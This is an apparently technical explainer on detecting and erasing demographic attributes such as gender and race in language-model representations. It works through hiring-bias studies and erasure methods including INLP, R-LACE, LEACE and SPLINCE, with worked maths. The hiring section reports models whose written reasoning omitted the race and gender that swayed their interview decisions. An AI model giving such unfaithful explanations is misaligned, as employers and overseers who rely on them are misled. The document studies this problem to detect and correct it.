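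If both of the decoder's figures come from the same conversations, then in at least 12% of them the decoder matched Llama's belief even though the person's survey answer showed that belief was wrong. A linear probe trained on true gender predicted Llama's revealed belief less well than the decoder did, perhaps because the probe had learned to make some of the inferences itself.

The 73% is hard to interpret without knowing how often Llama classified users as male. If it did so for 70% of them, a decoder that always answered "male" would match it 70% of the time. The result also covers only gender in one small model. For other attributes, and for the larger Llama-3.1-70B, Choi and colleagues could not find follow-up prompts that didn't heavily bias the answer. They could still compare the 70B decoder's answers with users' actual gender. The decoder was right 47% of the time, while asking the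 model directly gave the right answer 26% of the time with an open question and 6% with multiple choice, presumably because the larger model more often declined to guess.

The control test used short synthetic self-descriptions instead of PRISM. The researchers adjusted Llama's activations in 20 small steps until the decoder gave the target answer, then let Llama continue from the edited activations. They compared a decoder that read one middle layer with one that read every layer, and the two were about equally good at reading attributes. Edits made with the all-layer decoder usually moved Llama's replies to the target value, while edits made with the single-layer decoder changed the readout but changed the replies much less. This may be because the adjustment accepts any edit that alters the decoder's answer, including some that barely affect the information Llama uses to produce its replies.

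They also ran the test in reverse, by amplifying 14 neurons (individual units inside the model) that they had found to influence whether Llama placed a user in France. Llama's replies shifted towards France, and so did the readouts of both decoders, although neither had been trained on such edits. The single-layer decoder can therefore track a real change in the model, even though it is a poor tool for producing one.

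A probe's reading can also shift on weak evidence. *What Gives You Away*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment that made one kind of edit at a time to 48 neutral messages. Emoji shifted a gender probe's reading more than any of the nine other kinds of edit, including explicit self-disclosure. This result is only about the probe, so the chatbot's replies may not have changed too.

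### Hiring gaps that the written reasoning left out

In the main experiment of Karvonen and Marks, models used race and gender in interview decisions but gave other reasons for them. The experiment used 111 real IT résumés, each in versions that differed only in the name, pronouns and email address, which suggested a Black or White man or woman. The model had to say whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs on fair hiring. The gaps below are differences in interview rates, averaged over the four instructions.

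With a simple prompt, the gaps were under 2 percentage points in the four open models. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include: the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B selected Black candidates for interview 11 points more often than White candidates with the same résumé. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in any setting was 12 points, or 15 with one particular instruction. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, and the gender gaps were generally smaller.

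Small changes to the prompt could remove a gap or bring it back. When the commercial models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, the gap under the Meta prompt disappeared. It returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. So finding no gap with one prompt is weak evidence that there is none with another, and the equal hiring rates that Fuentes and Mueller found may not hold in a more realistic setting.

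Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender. They looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which had been trained with reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. In the setting they examined, it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. For 63 résumés, its decision changed between versions of the same résumé, and the reasoning never acknowledged a demographic factor in these cases.

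In one pair, the candidate had a military background and long experience in networks. The candidate got an interview under the name Tamika Williams, with reasoning that treated the skills as transferable and the military background as a sign of discipline. The same candidate was rejected under the name Todd Baker, partly for an outdated résumé format and too little experience in modern technology companies.

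The decisions leaned in one direction overall, which is the evidence that the model used race and gender. A single flip does not prove that either attribute caused it, because a borderline decision might flip with any change of name. The model's reasoning showed no sign of this pattern, so an employer who read only the explanations would have missed it.

Karvonen and Marks tested models that were current in mid-2025, and developers have since released several newer generations. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used the same résumés in *Biases in the Blind Spot* to test seven models, including the newer Grok 4.1 Fast. They had a language model suggest features that might sway a decision, compared decisions on résumés with and without each feature, and checked whether the reasoning cited that feature. They called a bias unverbalised if the reasoning cited the feature in no more than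 30% of the decisions that flipped when the feature was edited.

The unverbalised race and gender biases again favoured Black and female candidates, by about 3 to 5 points. But the models were less consistently silent about these attributes. Grok 4.1 Fast, for instance, cited gender too often for its gender bias to count as unverbalised. Arcuschin and colleagues count even a remark that gender is "not a factor" as citing it, so these citations do not necessarily admit bias.

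In the Singapore résumé study, Tan and colleagues found that asking models for a rationale did not reliably reduce bias and could increase it in some models.

### Affine concept editing

To close the gaps, Karvonen and Marks edited the activations of the four open models. Their method, affine concept editing, is a version of the midpoint edit in the two-number model. It has four steps at each layer, and the first three use only their synthetic decision scenarios.

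They first averaged the activations for each group, over all texts and token positions, which gives μ⁺ and μ⁻. They then subtracted one average from the other and divided each number in the difference by its standard deviation σ, so that numbers that vary a lot would not dominate. Scaling the result to length one gives the direction *u*:

$$\tilde d = \frac{\mu^{+} - \mu^{-}}{\sigma + 0.0001}, \qquad u = \frac{\tilde d}{\lVert \tilde d \rVert}$$

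The neutral position *m* is halfway between the two groups' positions along *u*:

$$m = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^{+}\cdot u + \mu^{-}\cdot u\right)$$

While the model is running, the edit shifts each representation *h* to that position:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u - m)\,u$$

The model continues its computation from *h*′. Karvonen and Marks subtracted one such correction for race and one for gender, at every token and layer.

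In the two-number model, the group averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so their difference is (3, 4). If the standard deviations are 1 and 2, the scaled difference is (3, 2), and *u* is about (0.83, 0.55). The groups' positions along *u* are 6.10 and 1.39, so their midpoint *m* is 3.74. The résumé at (5, 4) has position 6.38 along *u*, and the edit moves it to (2.81, 2.54).

The attribute can remain decodable after this edit. In the example, the group averages move to (2.04, 3.69) and (2.96, 2.31). They now have the same position along *u* but still differ, so a new probe could find a direction that separates them. Without the division by σ, both averages would be (2.5, 3). Karvonen and Marks kept this scaling because it reduced the damage to the Gemma-3 models. They aimed to stop race and gender from influencing decisions, without necessarily removing every trace of them as methods with formal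 guarantees of erasure aim to do.

The edit cut the gaps to under 1 point in most settings and under 2.5 points in all of them. It also worked in the college experiment, where the unedited models had favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse over those from Georgetown and Emory. Karvonen and Marks had matched the colleges by region and broad academic standing, which makes prestige or region a less likely explanation for the preference.

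To check for side effects, Karvonen and Marks ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and compared average interview rates before and after the edit. The rates in this table come from the realistic prompts.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interviewed before | Interviewed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
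| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Losses on MMLU range from 0.10 to 3.71 points. The edit changed interview rates by at most 1.8 points with the simple prompts. Karvonen and Marks attribute the larger changes under realistic prompts mainly to the edit correcting bias.

That explanation cannot account for all of the change in Gemma-3 12B, whose interview rate rose by 13.5 points. If the edit had only brought the four groups (Black and White women and men) to a common rate between their old rates, the average could have moved by at most 12 points, even with gaps of 12 points for both race and gender. The edit must also have made the model more lenient towards everybody. An employer who applied the edit would need to check the model's overall standard as well as the gaps between groups.

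In *Bi-Directional Bias Attribution*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) traced stereotyped outputs to particular neurons in three language models. Changing those neurons' activations reduced bias with little loss of overall performance.

### Why the race subspaces did not transfer as well

Nguyen and Tan had less success transferring an edit from one prompt to another. They tested two small models, Gemma 2B Instruct and LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct, on short synthetic profiles of university and job applicants. Gemma admitted 62% of applicants with White names and just under 50% of those with Black names. In the hiring task, one instruction not to discriminate more than doubled the bias score, and several others made Gemma reject every applicant.

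The bias score measures how much a model's decisions vary when the same qualifications appear under names from four groups (Asian, Black, Latino and White). It is the standard deviation of the four yes/no decisions, averaged over profiles and multiplied by 100. A score of 0 means each profile got the same decision under all four names, and 50 is the maximum. A model that rejects everybody also scores 0, so the score means little without the acceptance rate.

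They found their race subspaces with distributed alignment search, which looks directly for what the model uses. It takes two applicants, *s* and *t*, and transplants the part of the representation of *s* that lies in a candidate subspace *R* into the representation of *t*:

$$H(t)' = P_R^{\perp} H(t) + P_R H(s)$$

Here *H* is the representation, *P_R* keeps only the part inside *R*, and the other term keeps everything outside it. Training adjusts *R* so that the edited model makes the decision it would have made if applicant *t* had applicant *s*'s name. In Gemma, the best subspaces produced that decision 85% of the time for admissions and 84% for hiring.

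Averaging the race subspace across applicants reduced Gemma's bias score for admissions from 13.54 to 5.75 and raised the acceptance rate by 5 points. For hiring, the score fell from 8.55 to 5.31. Deleting the subspace lowered the admissions score further, to 2.60, but made Gemma reject every job applicant.

Nguyen and Tan then applied a subspace from the admissions task to other settings. On the hiring task, averaging lowered the bias score from 7.28 to 2.67. It failed when they kept the admissions task but presented each profile as a bulleted list instead of running text, and the acceptance rate fell from about 41% to 4%. When the profile stated the applicant's race outright, averaging lowered the score from 22.32 to 4.83. But averaging the entire representation did almost as well, so this is only weak evidence that the race subspace in particular was responsible. Transfer was even weaker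 in LLaMA.

Several differences in method could explain why Karvonen and Marks's edits generalized better. Nguyen and Tan trained their subspace to reproduce decisions under one prompt template. With 500 dimensions to adjust, the training could pick up features of that template along with race. Karvonen and Marks used a difference of means, which is not trained on decisions. Their synthetic texts also cover many situations, so the peculiarities of any one prompt are more likely to average out.

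The size and location of the edit also matter. Removing 500 of 2,048 dimensions deletes about a quarter of the representation, and deleting a random subspace of that size also made Gemma reject everybody. Karvonen and Marks changed one direction for race and one for gender at every token and layer, whereas Nguyen and Tan edited only the last token at a single layer. If a model infers race from several words, or infers it again at a later layer, an edit in one place can miss it.

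The models also differ, with 2 or 3 billion parameters in one study and 12 to 27 billion in the other. Larger models may represent race more consistently from one prompt to the next. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so the explanation is still unknown. Running the difference-of-means edit on Gemma 2B with the bulleted list would help separate the effect of the method from that of the model.

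### Why the bias favoured Black and female candidates

In Nguyen and Tan's study, Gemma favoured White applicants, but every gap that Karvonen and Marks found between Black and White candidates favoured Black candidates. Karvonen and Marks first suspected that the cause was Meta's culture text, which included phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds. They deleted those phrases, but gaps of similar size remained. The gaps also favoured Black candidates when they used a description of Palantir and a job in Texas.

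The instructions against bias are another possible cause, since they appeared in every prompt and might lead a model to overcompensate. But later evidence shows that models can favour Black-sounding names and women without such instructions. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen models pairs of profiles that were identical except for the name, matched to 6,007 real American job postings. Their prompt didn't mention bias. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, called back White-sounding names 2.12 points more often than Black-sounding ones and men 1.92 points more often than women. The thirteen later models either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points. They also either showed no gender gap or favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

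Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal came from post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a model that predicts text into an assistant, partly by rewarding the answers it wants. On this account, the original training text contained society's usual bias, early post-training overcorrected for it, and later versions moved towards neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White-sounding names, GPT-4o-mini (2024) favoured Black-sounding ones, and GPT-5.4-mini (2026) showed no significant gap for race or gender. But the comparison includes only one model from before the reversal, and training data and model size also changed between versions.

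An overcorrection could be deliberate or accidental. A developer might accept some bias against White men because the opposite bias would cause more embarrassment. Alternatively, training a model to write like a careful, educated person might also give it political attitudes common among such writers. The model might also reproduce hiring patterns it associates with large technology companies, which would help explain why company details mattered. The Palantir result is some evidence against this last explanation, but it is weak because it covers only one more technology company.

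Any explanation also has to allow for exceptions. In Singapore, Tan and colleagues found that 18 models favored résumés with markers of Chinese or Caucasian men over those with markers of Malay or Indian women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a preference for women as widespread in recent studies, but cites one in which ChatGPT reproduced the masculine framing of job advertisements in male-dominated fields. Nguyen and Tan found that, within a single task, Gemma admitted White applicants most often when names suggested race, but admitted only 19% of them when the profile stated race, compared with 57% of Black and 71% of Latino applicants.

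That reversal involved no change in training, so post-training cannot be the only cause. To test its contribution directly, researchers could run the same résumés through one model before and after post-training. If the bias changed sign, post-training would be responsible, and repeating the test at intermediate stages could show which part of it caused the change.

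## Linear erasure

After affine concept editing, two groups' average representations can still differ, which lets a new linear probe tell the groups apart. Linear erasure makes the averages equal, so a standard linear probe can't learn to separate the groups. The methods developed for this since 2020 differ mainly in how much else they change.

### Linear guardedness

A representation is linearly guarded for gender if no linear classifier predicts gender from it better than a constant guess. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) measures prediction by accuracy. Belrose and colleagues instead use loss, the penalty for wrong predictions that a classifier is trained to minimise. They prove that, under this definition, linear guardedness holds exactly when the average representation is the same for every gender. Nonlinear classifiers can often still recover gender.

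The proof that equal averages are enough covers convex losses, including the one logistic regression uses. A linear classifier gives a representation *h* the score *w* · *h* + *c*, so a group's average score is the score of its average representation. With a convex loss, replacing everybody's score with their group's average score never raises the average loss. If all groups have the same average representation, this replacement gives everybody the same score, which amounts to a constant guess. So no linear classifier can do better than the best constant guess.

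Conversely, suppose the averages differ, for example because some number in the representation is higher on average for women. A classifier that starts from the best constant guess can then lower its logistic loss by putting a tiny weight on that number. The representation was therefore not guarded.

The same condition also has a form that is easier to compute with. Let *z* be 1 for one group and 0 for the other, and let *p* be the first group's share of the data. Then

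$$\Sigma_{hz} = \operatorname{Cov}(h, z) = p(1-p)\,(\mu^{+} - \mu^{-})$$

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the group averages. The covariance is zero exactly when the averages are equal. Multiplying every representation by a matrix *P* changes the covariance to *P*Σ_hz, so a linear edit guards the attribute whenever *P*Σ_hz = 0. Many matrices meet this condition, which leaves room to choose one that does little other damage.

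The difference between loss and accuracy matters when the data are skewed. Suppose a representation is a single number, which is 0 for everybody in the first group, −1 for 90% of the second group and 9 for the other 10%. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression learns nothing. But if the groups are equally large, a linear rule that assigns everybody below −0.5 to the second group is right 95% of the time. Equal averages prevent the usual ways of training a linear probe from working, but a linear cut-off may still predict the group.

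### The Bias in Bios benchmark

Most erasure methods are tested on the same task, predicting people's professions while hiding their gender. *Bias in Bios* provides the data, 397,340 English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The biographies cover 28 occupations, from 1,406 rappers to 118,400 professors. The occupation labels come from each biography's first sentence, which is withheld from the classifier, and the gender labels come from the pronouns. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) still uses this data set for its main result.

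In a typical test, Google's language model BERT turns each biography into one representation, and an erasure method removes gender from it. Researchers then measure leakage by how accurately a new classifier predicts gender, and utility by how accurately a linear classifier predicts the profession. They also measure the true-positive-rate gap, which for a profession *y* is

$$\text{Gap}_y = P(\hat y = y \mid \text{woman}, y) - P(\hat y = y \mid \text{man}, y)$$

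where *ŷ* is the predicted profession. For example, a word-based classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data and 11.6% of those the classifier recognised, so a recruiter who relied on it would see even fewer women than the profession contains. Women tended to do worst in the occupations where they were rarest. The correlation between the gap and women's share of an occupation was 0.85.

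To get a single score, researchers square the 28 gaps, average them and take the square root. A score of 0 means the classifier recognises men and women equally well in every profession. However, predicting somebody's current job is only a stand-in for deciding whether to hire them, and the data set records gender as binary.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats two steps. They train a linear classifier to predict the attribute, then delete the direction that the classifier used. If θ_i is the classifier's direction in round *i*, scaled to length one, the projection becomes

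$$P_{i+1} = P_i - \theta_i\theta_i^{\top}$$

starting from the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The next classifier trains on what is left, and the process stops when a new classifier can no longer beat guessing.

They first tried INLP on GloVe, a table of word embeddings. They labelled words as male or female by their position between *he* and *she*, and a linear classifier could at first separate the two groups perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%. Deleting ten learned directions brought accuracy down to 54.4%, whereas deleting ten hand-picked ones, such as *woman* minus *man*, brought it down only to 80.7%. The embeddings therefore also encoded gender in directions that people would not have thought to check.

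On Bias in Bios, INLP used 300 classifiers to clean BERT's representations. The gap score fell from 0.184 to 0.095, and profession accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. With word counts instead of BERT, the gap score fell from 0.203 to 0.124 and accuracy rose from 78.2% to 80.1%.

In these runs, Ravfogel and colleagues refined the method by training each round's classifier on the biographies of one randomly chosen profession. They did so because a classifier might still detect gender within a profession. The averages for male and female nurses, for example, can differ even when the averages for all men and all women are equal.

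Erasure lowers task accuracy more when the attribute and the task are closely linked. In another test, the task was to tell happy tweets from sad ones, and the attribute was whether the author wrote in African American or Standard American English. When each dialect made up half of the happy tweets, INLP lowered accuracy only from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%, while the gap between the dialects fell from 0.45 to 0.15. Some of this loss was unavoidable, because dialect alone gives the right answer for 80% of such tweets and INLP removes that information.

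INLP also causes damage that it could avoid, as a small example shows. Two groups of equal size have representations (*a*, *b*) that average (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0). Over both groups together, *a* has variance 2, *b* has variance 1, and their covariance is 1:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The group averages differ only in *a*, so deleting *a* would make them equal. But a least-squares classifier points along (1, −1), because subtracting *b* cancels some of the noise in *a*. INLP deletes that direction, which sends (*a*, *b*) to ((*a* + *b*)/2, (*a* + *b*)/2). The group averages still differ, at (0.25, 0.25) and (−0.25, −0.25), so a second round deletes the only direction left, which erases the entire representation.

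### One direction instead of a hundred

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, describe erasure as a game between two players. One player chooses a linear classifier to make the prediction loss small. The other chooses which *k* directions to delete, to make the loss large:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_k}\ \sum_n \ell\big(z_n,\ g^{-1}(\theta^{\top} P h_n)\big)$$

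Here *ℓ* is the loss, *g*⁻¹ turns a score into a prediction, and 𝒫_k is the set of orthogonal projections that delete *k* directions. An orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point in the remaining space. INLP deletes the directions that the current best classifier uses, while the second player here chooses a deletion that raises the loss even for a classifier that has adapted to it.

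For linear regression, the exact solution to the game is to delete the direction of the covariance between the representation and the attribute. In the small example, that direction is (1, 0), so the edit sends (*a*, *b*) to (0, *b*). There is no such formula for classifiers such as logistic regression. The set of projections is also awkward to search, because a mixture of two projections is usually not a projection. Ravfogel and colleagues' method, R-LACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure), therefore allows mixtures during the search and improves the classifier and the projection in alternating steps.

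R-LACE lowered gender accuracy on GloVe to almost 50% by deleting one direction, while INLP did not reach that level after deleting 20. On Bias in Bios, a classifier could predict gender from BERT's representations with 99.3% accuracy before erasure, compared with 53.5% for always guessing the more common gender. R-LACE lowered gender accuracy to 52.5% by deleting one direction, and profession accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. INLP left gender accuracy at 99.0% after deleting one direction. Deleting 100 directions lowered it to 53.2%, but also lowered profession accuracy by 7.2 points.

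The results were less encouraging for fairness. After BERT itself was trained to predict professions, R-LACE cut the accuracy of gender prediction from 96.9% to 54.6%, but the gap score fell only from 0.123 to 0.117. The 28-profession classifier evidently made little use of the direction R-LACE removed.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) describes a simpler method, which deletes the difference between the two group averages in a single step. On word embeddings, this hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours. By the covariance formula, one deletion is enough for two groups because it makes their averages equal.

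### The closed form and its least-change property

Deleting a direction by orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest place in the remaining space. That sounds like the gentlest possible edit, but it isn't. Guarding the attribute only fixes which direction has to disappear, and leaves open where the points should land. Belrose and colleagues choose the landing places that change the representations least on average. Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), is a formula that needs no iterative training:

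$$r(h) = h - W^{+}\,\Pi\,W\,(h - \mu), \qquad W = (\Sigma^{1/2})^{+}$$

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the representations, and the superscript + marks a generalised inverse. The formula first subtracts μ from *h* and applies *W*, which "whitens" the data by giving every direction in which they vary a variance of 1 and removing correlations between directions. Π keeps only the part that correlates with the attribute. Then *W*⁺ reverses the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from *h*.

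With two groups and an invertible Σ, the formula becomes simpler. Writing δ for μ⁺ − μ⁻,

$$r(h) = h - \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\ \delta$$

The fraction measures the attribute along Σ⁻¹δ, the direction of a least-squares classifier. LEACE then moves the representation along δ, the difference of means. In the two-number model of résumés, the classifier's direction was better for measuring the attribute, and the difference of means was better for moving the representation.

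In the small example, δ is (1, 0) and μ is (0, 0). The numerator is *a* − *b* and the denominator is 1, so

$$r(a, b) = (a, b) - (a - b)(1, 0) = (b, b)$$

The mean squared change under LEACE is the average of (*a* − *b*)², which is 2 − 2 × 1 + 1 = 1. Orthogonal projection sends (*a*, *b*) to (0, *b*), so its mean squared change is the average of *a*², which is 2. Both edits move the two group averages to (0, 0) and keep only *b*, but LEACE replaces *a* with the best linear estimate of *a* from *b* instead of with zero.

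No other linear edit does better here. Any linear edit that guards the attribute can't use *a*, so it sends (*a*, *b*) to (*cb*, *db*) for some constants *c* and *d*. The mean squared change is then 2 − 2*c* + *c*² + (1 − *d*)², which is smallest when *c* and *d* are both 1. Belrose and colleagues prove this in general for affine edits, which multiply by a matrix and add a constant. The same edit is best no matter how one weights the directions when measuring the change.

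Edits outside this family can be smaller still. *Free Form LEACE*, from EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, derives the smallest edit when any function of the representation is allowed. The group's *Oracle LEACE* also uses each person's true label. It subtracts the average of the person's group and adds the overall average, so in the small example everybody moves by 0.5, for a mean squared change of 0.25. But an employer would have to know every applicant's gender to hide it, whereas ordinary LEACE needs labels only while it is being fitted. Shifting each group differently can also leave a new trace that nonlinear classifiers can detect. For instance, if everybody's numbers were whole before the edit, the decimals afterward could reveal their group.

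On Bias in Bios, LEACE reduced the accuracy of gender prediction to the level of guessing, with a smaller edit than R-LACE, and ran about a hundred times faster. The table shows the results for BERT without fine-tuning on professions.

| Method | Profession accuracy, before → after | Gap score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| INLP, 300 classifiers (2020) | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 |
| INLP, 100 directions (2022) | 79.1% → 71.9% | 0.145 → 0.099 |
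| R-LACE, one direction (2022) | 79.1% → 78.9% | 0.145 → 0.109 |
| LEACE, original profession classifier (2023) | 79.3% → 77.3% | 0.198 → 0.084 |
| LEACE, refitted profession classifier (2023) | 79.3% → 78.1% | 0.198 → 0.158 |

The starting points differ because the set-ups did, so the changes within a row mean more than comparisons between rows. LEACE more than halved the gap score, but most of that improvement disappeared once the researchers refitted the profession classifier to the erased representations. Refitting can bring a gap back because the average representations of male and female surgeons may still differ. The INLP and R-LACE figures come from refitted classifiers, so the last row is the fairer comparison for them. INLP's reduction in 2020 was probably large partly because it erased gender within professions, which is where the gap score measures it.

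### Keeping what the task needs

LEACE makes the smallest change overall, but it doesn't take account of what the representation is for. If most surgeons in the data are men, the direction that separates surgeons from other people overlaps with the gender direction, and erasing gender distorts it. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second requirement. Their method, SPLINCE, must also preserve the covariance between the representation and the task label *y*:

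$$P\,\Sigma_{hz} = 0, \qquad P\,\Sigma_{hy} = \Sigma_{hy}$$

Among the edits that meet both conditions, SPLINCE makes the smallest change. For centred data the solution is

$$P = W^{+} V (U^{\top} V)^{-1} U^{\top} W$$

where *W* is the whitening matrix from LEACE. After whitening, the columns of *U* span everything uncorrelated with the attribute. The columns of *V* span the task's directions, plus whatever is unrelated to both the task and the attribute.

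Suppose the covariance with the task label in the small example points along (1, 2). LEACE would turn this into (2, 2). SPLINCE sends (*a*, *b*) to (*b*/2, *b*), which leaves (1, 2) unchanged but raises the mean squared change from 1 to 1.25. The increase can be much larger when the task and the attribute nearly coincide. If the covariance pointed along (10, 1), SPLINCE would have to send (*a*, *b*) to (10*b*, *b*), and the mean squared change would be 82.

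Holstege and colleagues prove that methods which delete the same directions lead to the same predictions if somebody then refits a linear classifier without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). In the small example, a classifier that receives (0, *b*) can make any prediction that one receiving (*b*, *b*) can, because both inputs contain only *b*. After such a refit, LEACE's smaller change and SPLINCE's preserved covariance make no difference to the predictions.

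If training penalizes squared weights, it matters where erasure moves the representations. For example, a classifier that receives (*b*, *b*) can give *b* a total weight of 1 by putting one half on each copy. The squared weights then add up to 0.5 instead of 1, so the penalty is smaller. Where the representations end up matters even more for a language model whose later layers stay fixed, because those layers are fitted to representations like the ones in training.

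Holstege and colleagues tested the case with a penalty on a simplified version of Bias in Bios, in which a classifier had to distinguish professors from everyone else. They varied how strongly being a professor correlated with being a man in the training data, and removed that correlation from the test data. As the correlation grew stronger, SPLINCE increasingly outperformed LEACE in overall accuracy and in accuracy for the combination of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy.

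They also edited the last layer of three Llama models, without retraining, and had the models continue sentences such as "the plumber wanted that". They aimed to remove stereotypes (plumbers are men) but keep facts (waitresses are women). Each profession had a stereotype score and a factual score. In Llama 2 7B, each extra point on the stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.59 before editing. LEACE reduced this factor to 0.85 and SPLINCE to 0.79, where 1 would mean no effect. For the factual score, the factor was 15.7 before editing, 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLINCE.

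So SPLINCE strengthened the model's use of facts about gender rather than just preserving it. In Llama 3 8B, by contrast, the factor for facts fell from 19.0 to 13.4 with SPLINCE and to 7.7 with LEACE. Preserving a covariance evidently does not always preserve behaviour, although SPLINCE kept more of the factual information in all three models. It sometimes failed in middle layers, and Holstege and colleagues suspect that preserving the covariance there distorts the representations too much.

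### Erasing at every layer

Later layers of a language model can reconstruct gender after it is erased at one layer, so Belrose and colleagues introduced concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer.

Fitting all the edits on the unedited model and switching them on together may fail, because each edit changes what the later layers receive. Concept scrubbing fits them in order:

1. Run the training texts as far as the first layer's input, and fit LEACE there.
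2. Apply that edit, and pass the edited representations through the layer.
3. Fit LEACE on the result, and continue in the same way to the last layer.

INLP is too destructive to use at every layer, because deleting dozens of directions at each one would turn the model's output into gibberish. LEACE can make some representations longer. In early experiments, the lengths grew out of control at certain layers until the model produced no valid output. Belrose and colleagues solved this by mixing in just enough of an orthogonal projection, which never lengthens a representation.

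Concept scrubbing was tested on parts of speech, such as noun and verb, not on personal traits. The test measured a model's error in predicting text, in bits per byte, so lower scores are better. LLaMA 7B scored 0.69 before scrubbing and 1.73 after. Erasing the same number of random directions left the score at 0.69, so the model does seem to depend on information about parts of speech. An older erasure method that uses orthogonal projection raised the score to 3.24, which would have greatly exaggerated that dependence.

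Even LEACE may have removed more than parts of speech from some models. Pythia 6.9B went from 0.64 to 3.57, whereas guessing each token by its overall frequency alone scores 2.66. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still beat that. Belrose and colleagues call for tests on narrower concepts that check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

### Labels for every token

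Parts of speech suit concept scrubbing because every word has one, and Belrose and colleagues could use an automatic tagger to label millions of tokens. An applicant's gender, however, belongs to a whole résumé, not to individual words such as "the". A language model that reads from left to right also cannot represent the applicant's gender until it reaches the first clue.

One way round this is to give every token the label of the whole text, much as Karvonen and Marks averaged activations over all positions. LEACE then makes the average activation over all tokens the same for each label. Most of those tokens may carry little information about gender, and the averages right after a word like "midwife" can still differ between labels.

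Another way is to leave out tokens that have no value for the concept. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) fits LEACE only on contexts where the next word would express the concept, because in the vast majority of contexts it would not. This gives cleaner labels, but the erasure guarantee does not cover the excluded tokens, where a model might still store what it has inferred about a person.

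*LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, averages the token representations of each text and applies LEACE to the average. This solves the labelling problem for a classifier that works from the average, but not for a chatbot, which generates its replies from the representations of individual tokens. The benchmark uses LEACE only on three small fine-tuned models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. It also leaves out gender, on the grounds that LEACE requires a concept to be either present or absent. That restriction seems unnecessary, since the theorem allows any set of categories and Belrose and colleagues had already used LEACE to erase gender.

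In larger models, researchers often edit a single layer. *MANCE* (2026) tests LEACE at the middle layer of language models from 13 families and uses it as the first step of a more powerful method.

The labels also have to cover every group the model will be used on. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026) uses LEACE to remove information about a sentence's language from the representations of three models, including Llama 3.1 8B. A linear classifier's accuracy at identifying the language dropped clearly for languages in the fitting data but stayed at almost 100% for others. A developer who fits an edit on Black and White applicants therefore can't assume that it hides the ethnicity of Asian applicants.

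## Nonlinear erasure and its cost

Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the four possible points are equally common. The attribute is whether the two signs agree, so one group has the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the other has (1, −1) and (−1, 1). LEACE only makes the groups' averages equal, and both groups already average (0, 0), so it leaves every point where it is. But the product of the two numbers is always 1 in the first group and −1 in the second, so a classifier that can multiply them identifies the group every time.

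Language models' representations leak in a similar way. *MANCE* covers 39 combinations of a language model and a concept to erase, such as gender. After erasure with LEACE alone, a nonlinear probe still predicted the concept better than guessing, by about 19 percentage points on average.

A representation has nonlinear guardedness if no classifier of any kind can predict the attribute from it with a lower loss than a constant guess. This requires the representation to be statistically independent of the attribute, which means that its whole distribution, not just its average, must be the same in every group.

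Independence alone is easy to achieve, because replacing every representation with random numbers is enough. The difficulty is keeping everything else. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper limit on what can survive:

$$I(r; h) \le H(h \mid z)$$

Here *h* is the original representation, *r* the erased one and *z* the attribute. The left side is the information that *r* carries about *h*, in bits, and the right side is the information in *h* that *z* does not provide. A point in the example carries 2 bits, of which the attribute accounts for 1, so at most 1 bit can remain after erasure. Keeping the first number and deleting the second reaches this limit, since the first number is 1 for half of each group.

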